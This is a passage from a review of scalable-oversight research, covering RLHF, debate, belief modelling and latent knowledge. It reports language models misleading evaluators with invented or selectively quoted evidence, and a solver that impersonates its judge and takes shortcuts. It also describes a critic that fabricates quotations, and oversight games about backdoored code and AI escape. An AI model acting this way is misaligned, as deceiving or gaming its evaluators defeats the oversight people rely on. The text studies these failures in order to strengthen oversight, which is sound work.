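*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with real evaluators. Earlier researchers had usually induced misleading behaviour on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive. Wen and colleagues tested whether such behaviour would appear under ordinary RLHF.

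They trained small language models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators usually tried only two or three simple tests of their own. This reward matched evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other.

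The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronics students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
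|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. In the first reading experiment, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, worse than guessing. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence and made consistent arguments for false answers. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people check for.

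*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that flaws in the experiment probably exaggerated the effect. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw only the first few hundred words, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. Without that information, the model could still learn to be persuasive even though it couldn't learn to answer correctly.

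Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they removed the full passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended partly on the older model or its prompt.

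Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, the other reading experiment, or the programming task, in which about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short. The original study is still evidence that its trained models misled real people, but it is much weaker evidence that RLHF has this effect when the model has a fair chance to learn the task. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the underlying risk, and say that training on users' approval has already led production systems to mislead people. Their result is mildly encouraging for amplified oversight, since accuracy improved once the reward model could check arguments against the passage. But the model in training also received the full passage, so the rerun doesn't show how much of the gain came from better evaluation.

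### Training with a debate opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) directly tests whether debate can prevent this kind of reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces the human evaluator with a language model. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. The two models were about equally good at the problems at the start, but the model in training soon became better than the judge.

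They compared three sources of reward:

- **Judge alone.** The judge reads the solution and decides whether the final answer is correct. This was the baseline.
- **Debate.** A critic reads the solution and argues against it, and the judge reads both before deciding. The same model learns to play solver and critic.
- **Known answers.** A program checks the final answer against the correct one. This approximates the best result that a judge could produce.

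The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic could reason privately at length, but its visible critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the judge's scores kept rising |
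| Debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, but this was only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability of accuracy after its peak more important, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training went into solving problems.

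Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or an opponent in comments it added to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop the same tricks, but it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

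These tricks spread easily because one trick can work on every problem, whereas a mathematical method may work on only a few. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, the model trained on known answers did much worse on new problems, while the model trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its ability to win the judge's approval. Even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect an AI's behaviour widely.

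They also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The baseline started to fail sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply helped further, bringing accuracy close to what the stronger judge achieved without a reply. The critic invented quotations and wrote in capital letters, and the solver responded with capitals and accusations. The reply still seems to have helped, perhaps because it made the judge pay more attention to the mathematics.

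Simpler changes to the baseline made things worse. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and requiring the solver to write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy.

### When the critic fools the judge

A critic can exploit the judge's errors too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses until it won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens in debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. The word limit prevented it, but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw properly.

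Telling the critic to be honest made no difference. In some runs, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and in others to make the best case against every solution. It learned to attack solutions in both, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies as long as the solver becomes more accurate and better aligned, because developers use only the solver's first answer after training.

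Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that study, the solver's accuracy rose even though the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. This can happen because the solver learns from differences in reward. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it makes many mistakes, but correct solutions still earn three times as much reward on average. If the critic wins every debate, all solutions earn the same reward and the solver learns nothing. Elasky and colleagues note that rejecting a good answer does less harm than approving a wrong one, because it only withholds a reward.

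Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could already solve and check well. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning. In the Google DeepMind study, the model still had much to learn about both solving and criticising. The short critiques may matter at least as much, since the critic in that study also took over when its critiques had no length limit. The two studies also used different models and training methods, so comparing them can't show what caused the difference.

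Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic matched or underperformed the baseline, and they concluded that training both sides is essential. But they also cite Gould and colleagues, who approximated training by selecting the best of many outputs and found that optimising the critic added little.

A better critic may not be enough if the judge can't use its criticism. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the known answers, and it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tended to keep its initial verdict.

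### Oversight across wider gaps

The judge and solver in this study were fairly close in ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what happens as the gap grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They then measured how skill at each game increased with general ability, using Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena for general ability. In the Elo system, which is also used to rank chess players, a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about 9% of games.

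They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table gives the estimated success rate with the best number of steps when the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
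|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not become more successful | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, opponents stay about the same | 9.4% |

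A judge who guesses in debate is right half the time, so the estimated benefit of debate over guessing at this gap is less than two percentage points, even though debate's figure is much higher than the others. Success in the games generally falls further as the gap widens, and for debate it settles at about 50%.

These numbers are rough. Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the results of longer chains from the trends they had fitted. They treated the steps as independent, although a mistake at one step could make a mistake at the next more likely. They also told the opponents to win but did not train them to do so. Training could teach an opponent to exploit a particular overseer, as the solver learned to exploit its judge. The results support the concern that a larger gap makes oversight harder, but the exact percentages are weak evidence about real systems.

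### Does either approach keep pace?

Supporters of amplified oversight argue that it improves along with the AI. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely to keep preventing reward hacking than continually updating a reward model, because debate uses the AI's own abilities to help the judge. They did not test the two against each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. An error model that developers fit once and never change is one such source.

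But developers could refit the error model as the AI's behaviour changes, just as they can refit a reward model during RLHF. In the install example, developers could ask evaluators what they believe when a log ends with "all checks complete", and replace 0.8 with 0.95. The algorithm would then again infer the correct value of 10.

Refitting works only after the AI's behaviour has changed, and only if developers know what to ask about. It also requires information about the evaluator's beliefs, which new scores alone may not provide. It does not help with harms that evaluators never recognise. Amplified oversight has some advantage here because a critic may point out such a harm before anyone thinks to look for it.

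The other reply is to build the error model from the strong AI, as Lang and Forré propose. A more capable AI should recognise more of the real features of its behaviour, so the part of the error model that represents those features could improve with the AI. The part that represents evaluators' beliefs may not need to become more capable, because the evaluators stay much the same. It only has to cover their reactions to new behaviour.

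This reply is plausible, but training could undermine it. If developers keep a frozen copy of the AI to recognise features, the version in training may learn to exploit the copy's mistakes. If they update the copy, its internal activity may change enough that the values they fitted to it no longer apply. Lang and Forré also acknowledge that a model may be unable to read everything an AI does in a very complex environment. The model's account of what happened would then be another set of beliefs, which could be wrong like the evaluator's.

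Debate has a similar weakness, because the AI's help gets better as the AI improves but the human judge stays the same. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current AI systems as judges when training the next generation, while people design the rules of debate and audit the results. The judges would then improve too, but each generation would depend on the one before, as in the chains that Engels and colleagues studied.

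Debate currently has better evidence of remaining effective under optimisation, although that evidence comes from mathematics and depends on a word limit the researchers chose by trial and error. The belief-aware method of Lang and colleagues has been tested only on toy problems in which the algorithm knew the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. A comparable test would train a language model on values inferred with an imperfect belief model, continue training well past the point of peak accuracy, and measure whether refitting prevents a decline.

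## Combining the two approaches

Developers can combine amplified oversight with error modelling. A critic or a debate can correct some of the evaluator's mistakes, and a belief model can account for those that remain. Lang and Forré list such combinations as future work, and so far only theory and small worked examples support them.

### What each method assumes about the evaluator

The main ways of learning from feedback differ in how they treat the gap between the features a behaviour really has (f) and the features the evaluator believes it has (b). The table applies Lang and Forré's comparison to the install example, where the evaluator values a working install at 10 and a failed one at −10.

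| Method | What it assumes about b and f | What it learns about installs |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified oversight | Help makes b equal f for every behaviour | The right values, if the help always works |
| Easy-to-hard generalisation | b equals f in the cases used for training | The right values, if those cases include successes and failures |
| Ordinary RLHF | b equals f, although nothing ensures this | That a hidden failure is worth 6 |
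| Weak-to-strong generalisation | b differs from f, but the learner will correct the difference | Depends on the learner |
| Belief modelling | b may differ from f in ways the developer can describe | The right values, if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough |

Easy-to-hard generalisation trains an AI only on cases that people judge correctly, and relies on it to apply what it learns to harder ones. For example, evaluators could give −10 to visible errors and 10 to installs they have watched running. The algorithm can learn both values from these scores, and apply them to cases with hidden failures if it can recognise those failures. But if all the easy cases are visible errors, the scores contain no information about the value of success. As in belief modelling, the cases must vary enough to leave no ambiguity. Lang and Forré cite some evidence that models generalise in this way, from Hase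 and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models could carry over what they learned from easy science questions to hard ones.

Weak-to-strong generalisation keeps the flawed labels. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that strong models trained on weaker models' labels could become more accurate than those labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, describe this as a bias towards correct answers that large models often have from earlier training. A strong model that already has a clear concept of working software might use it to explain the evaluator's approval and treat the approved failures as noise. But it might also learn that clean logs earn approval, which fits the evaluator's scores perfectly. Systematic errors are easier to learn than random ones, so there is less reason to trust this method when evaluators make the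 same mistake every time.

Lang and Forré classify their proposal as weak-to-strong generalisation because it learns from evaluators who may be mistaken. They also suggest combining it with easy-to-hard generalisation, by training on every case where the developer's model correctly describes the evaluator's beliefs. These should include all the easy cases, and would also include cases like the clean log, where the evaluator is unsure but the developer knows how unsure.

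### Why imperfect help can be enough

Suppose again that the agent suppresses every error message. Working and failed installs then look the same, so both get a 6. That score is consistent with the true values, 10 for a working install and −10 for a failed one, but it is also consistent with 5 and 10.

Now add a critic that can check only a few signs of trouble, so its report always leaves some doubt. After reading the report, the evaluator has the belief (0.95, 0.05) if the install worked and (0.3, 0.7) if it failed. The scores become 9 and −4, which gives two equations:

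- Working install: 0.95 × r₁ + 0.05 × r₂ = 9
- Hidden failure: 0.3 × r₁ + 0.7 × r₂ = −4

Multiplying the equation for the working install by 14 gives 13.3 × r₁ + 0.7 × r₂ = 126. Subtracting the other equation leaves 13 × r₁ = 130, so r₁ = 10 and therefore r₂ = −10. The algorithm recovers the right values even though the evaluator still thinks there is a 30% chance that the failed install worked.

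Neither remedy does this well alone. The table shows when each agent would run the installer if leaving the computer alone is worth 0.

| Method | Working install | Hidden failure | Agent runs the installer if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, no critic | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| Belief model, no critic | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Could be anything |
| RLHF with the critic | 9 | −4 | 31% |
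| Belief model with the critic | 10 | −10 | 50% |

The critic makes RLHF much safer, but the agent would still run an installer with a 40% chance of success, even though doing so has an average true value of −2. The belief model removes this error.

Better help also reduces the effect of mistakes in the belief model. Suppose the developer's estimate of the evaluator's belief after a hidden failure is off by 0.1 in either direction. With this critic, the agent's threshold becomes 43% or 57% instead of 50%. A weaker critic might leave the evaluator with the beliefs (0.85, 0.15) after a success and (0.7, 0.3) after a failure. The same mistake would move the threshold to 27% or 73%, because the evaluator's beliefs after a success and a failure are so similar.

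Combining the two approaches therefore reduces what each one has to do. Belief modelling generally requires evaluators to recognise every kind of problem some of the time, and a critic can help them do this without catching every instance. The belief model can in turn correct for flaws that the critic describes too vaguely to convince the evaluators.

However, the developer now has to model how evaluators respond to the critic. The fact-checking experiments suggest that this response can be far from sensible, since people who saw an AI's verdicts relied on them too much. A developer who assumed that evaluators weighed the reports carefully would infer the wrong values. As a precaution, the developer could show evaluators reports on installs with known outcomes and ask what they believe. The developer would have to repeat this whenever further training made the critic more persuasive.

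### A debate that allows for mistakes

Debate's guarantees assume that the judge decides the last claim correctly, so debate could also use an allowance for error. Irving proposed one in a 2025 post by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. This allowance covers mistakes when nobody knows where they are. Irving hopes that other methods can handle mistakes when developers do know where they are, and an error model seems well suited to that.

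The proposal assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. It then adds three rules to the debate:

1. The challenger chooses a way of marking questions that the debate might put to the judge.
2. It may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. If the debate reaches a marked question, the challenger can replace the judge's answer with any other.

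If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only with an argument that survives every such set of changes. The judge's real mistakes make up at most a fraction ε, so the challenger could mark and correct exactly those, and a false claim that relies on them would lose.

In the install debate, the defender could win with a false claim because the judge believed that a program must run if its main files are present. Under these rules, the challenger can mark questions about whether the files prove anything and change the answers to "no". The defender then needs other evidence, such as output from the running program, and it has none if the program does not run.

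This protection also makes it harder for honest defenders to win, because the challenger can overwrite correct answers too. A defender whose true claim depends on one judgement will lose, so the defender needs several independent arguments. These rules, like prover-estimator debate, may therefore suit software better than contracts.

A list of marked questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests cross-examination, in which a saved copy of the challenger decides whether to mark each question. The system resets the copy every time so that its answers cannot depend on earlier ones. Developers can draw questions from μ to check that the copy doesn't mark too many. However, the copy must have worked out its strategy before the debate begins, which could be very hard. Also, debaters with limited computing power can protect only against sets of mistakes that they can describe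 efficiently.

#### Which questions, and how many mistakes?

Irving does not settle how to choose μ. It could be the distribution of questions that people normally answer, or the distribution that trained debaters put to the judge, and these may be very different. Suppose judges are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions. Debaters might learn to ask strange questions, mostly from that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong in most debates. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but may not know how often people answer them correctly.

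A commenter on the UK AISI post asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to check the judge against. Irving suggested two methods. For some questions, developers can pay for more accurate answers, for example from teams of experts with plenty of time, and compare them with the judge's answers. If they know μ, this gives an estimate of ε. Otherwise, they can raise ε until debate stops making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by whether debate still makes progress rather than by what is safe.

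The same commenter doubted that many claims have arguments robust enough to win. Suppose μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so the challenger can mark 100 of them. If only 20 questions bear on whether a particular program runs, the challenger can mark all 20, and no defender can win. The commenter's example was an imaginary judge that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. The answers that matter for any one program are a tiny fraction of the total, so the challenger could overwrite every one. This objection assumes that the challenger sees the question under debate before choosing its marks. If it had to choose earlier, it would need to foresee the judge's mistakes on every topic.

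### Judges in the debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving wrote with three colleagues, shows where a limit on judges' mistakes would fit in a safety case, meaning the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers train the agent by debate before and during its use.

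The argument is that this training keeps all but a small fraction of the agent's answers correct, and that so few mistakes could not cause unacceptable harm in this setting. It therefore does not require perfect judges. The researchers expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. People may misjudge claims, and the model that stands in for them as judge may misrepresent what they would have said, so the safety case needs a limit on the systematic errors from both.

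Trial debates could provide evidence about people's errors, especially in subjects such as mathematics where researchers can check the answers. But the results may not carry over to other subjects, and people may have biases that nobody has identified. The researchers also don't know what level of systematic error would be low enough. Irving's rules could make this question more precise. Developers could ask whether judges are wrong less often than the ε that a debate can tolerate, though they would still need evidence that this is true.

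In the sketch, the researchers also suggest a simple form of error modelling, in which debaters can block kinds of claims that people are likely to misjudge systematically. They limit the agent's work to technical questions without value judgements, partly because they expect less systematic bias there. They still expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case to achieve.

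*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. It argues that they tend to justify a system after developers have built it, when they should help people find and reduce hazards throughout its life. For debate, this would mean measuring judges' errors from early in training, while developers can still change the protocol.

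### Measuring how judges go wrong

Blocking the claims that people misjudge requires a way to identify them. One proposal uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they answer "yes". Researchers would ask the judge to rate each sub-claim in a debate, and then calculate

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

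where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, and about 2 for 98%.

Suppose a careful judge accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones, while a trusting judge accepts 98% of true claims and 50% of false ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but the trusting judge needs less evidence to accept a claim. If half of all claims are true, 84% of the claims the careful judge accepts are true, compared with 66% for the trusting judge.

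An algorithm that models the trusting judge's habits can give their approvals less weight and their rejections more, since 96% of the claims they reject are false. Reweighting cannot help a judge with a d′ of 0, who accepts true and false claims equally often and so needs better evidence or a better critic.

A related measure, meta-d′, shows how well a judge's confidence tracks whether they are right. If it is much lower than d′, the judge may be overconfident or easy to manipulate. It is then risky for an algorithm to give extra weight to the judge's confident verdicts.

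The full proposal trains one AI debater on data from psychology experiments so that it can exploit human biases, while its opponent has no such training. A third model trains on the same data and estimates how likely each sub-claim is to exploit a bias. The system then withholds risky sub-claims or shows them to the judge with a warning. It is unclear whether a model that predicts people's choices in short experiments could recognise manipulation in an open debate. If it raised too many false alarms, it would block honest arguments.

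Calculating d′ also requires claims whose truth the researchers already know. A judge who does well on these claims may do worse on the ones that trained debaters choose, so the measurements have the same problem as Irving's choice of μ.

### Using what the AI knows

An agent that hides a failed install may represent the failure in its internal activity. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of extracting this information, which they called "eliciting latent knowledge". One approach is to train a reporter, a system that reads a model's internal activity and answers questions such as "Does the program run?"

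Lang and Forré treat a reliable reporter as a form of amplified oversight. The reporter would translate the AI's concepts into ones the evaluator understands, so the evaluator would know that the install had failed and could score it correctly. This requires finding the translation and putting it in a form people can use.

Belief modelling needs only that a suitable translation exists, which is a much weaker requirement than having to find it. With a covering model, nobody has to find out which pattern of activity represents a working install. However, nobody can interpret the weights that the developer fits to the evaluator's scores. If the weights reward something undesirable, the developer may discover this only from the agent's behaviour.

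A reporter is hard to train because people can check only some of its answers. One reporter might state what the AI represents as true, while another predicts what a person would believe after reading the log. They would give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, but different answers about hidden failures. Shah and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in telling a model's own knowledge from that of someone it is simulating. They note that methods that learn from human labels work well when the labels are correct, but nobody knows how well these methods extend to questions too hard for people.

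Better feedback may therefore not be enough to produce an honest reporter. Shah and colleagues mention that training may need an extra constraint, such as imitative generalisation. This method trains an AI to draw the conclusions that a person would draw from the data, instead of training it directly on people's answers to each question.

Eliciting latent knowledge fails if the reporter predicts what people would believe, but a belief model needs such a reporter to represent b. A method that could reliably separate this reporter from one that reports the model's latent knowledge would provide both f and b. Progress on this problem would therefore help with both error modelling and amplified oversight.

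Researchers could use even a partial translation to test a belief model. Sparse autoencoders convert a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Lang and Forré suggest training one on a capable network, then applying it to the version of the network that is meant to model the evaluator's beliefs. In the install example, researchers could give that version a log that looks clean but contains a subtle sign of failure that evaluators miss. If the feature for a working install was close to zero, the network would have detected the failure, and its activity would be a poor model of the evaluator's beliefs.

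### Dividing the budget between cheap and costly judgements

Help from critics, debates and experts costs money, so developers must also decide how many judgements to use it for. Mallen and Belrose studied a simplified version of this choice. They trained a language model, Llama-3 8B, to answer questions with two possible answers, first on cheap labels from a much smaller model and then on accurate labels. They priced an accurate label at a notional $1 and, in their main experiments, a cheap one at 10 cents. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three sets of questions.

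| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, the model learned more from many cheap labels than from a few accurate ones. Accurate labels alone were best with a large budget, and a mixture worked best in between. At $257, the best mixture had about nine cheap labels for every accurate one, which split the money almost equally. The model quickly learned roughly what the task was from cheap labels, after which each extra dollar was better spent on accurate ones.

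Mallen and Belrose also tried saving the accurate labels for the questions the model was least certain about after its first stage of training. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error. Showing the model two labelled examples in its prompt helped more, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65.

Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. Using 256 accurate labels elicited most of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's knowledge about a set of exam questions, but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. This suggests that a mixture is best at lower budgets for stronger models than for weaker ones, but Mallen and Belrose consider the evidence weak.

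The experiment is only a rough guide to human feedback. A small model's mistakes may be less consistent than people's. The costly labels were the true answers, and neither a critic nor a debate can guarantee those. The models date from 2024, and the tasks were much simpler than evaluating an agent's work.

The training also treated every label as accurate. With a belief model, developers could also use the high-effort judgements to learn how the low-effort ones go wrong. Suppose evaluators watch a few installs closely and give 10 to those that work and −10 to those that fail. If they give a clean log a 6 when they can see only the log, the developer can work out that they assign a probability of 0.2 to a hidden failure, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6.

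The developer can then use cheap judgements to infer how much evaluators value other outcomes. For example, if evaluators give a 2 to a clean log that also shows the installer deleted the user's settings, the deletion is worth −4 to them, provided it doesn't change their confidence that the install worked. On this plan, the developer should use the costly judgements for the cases where it is least sure what evaluators believe. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would work better than simply buying more accurate labels.

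The evaluators' values, learned from labour-intensive judgements, could also help the developer keep the belief model up to date. If the phrase "all checks complete" raises the score for a clean log, the developer can calculate the evaluators' new beliefs from the new score without asking about them. This works only if the evaluators' values haven't changed and they don't care about the phrase itself.
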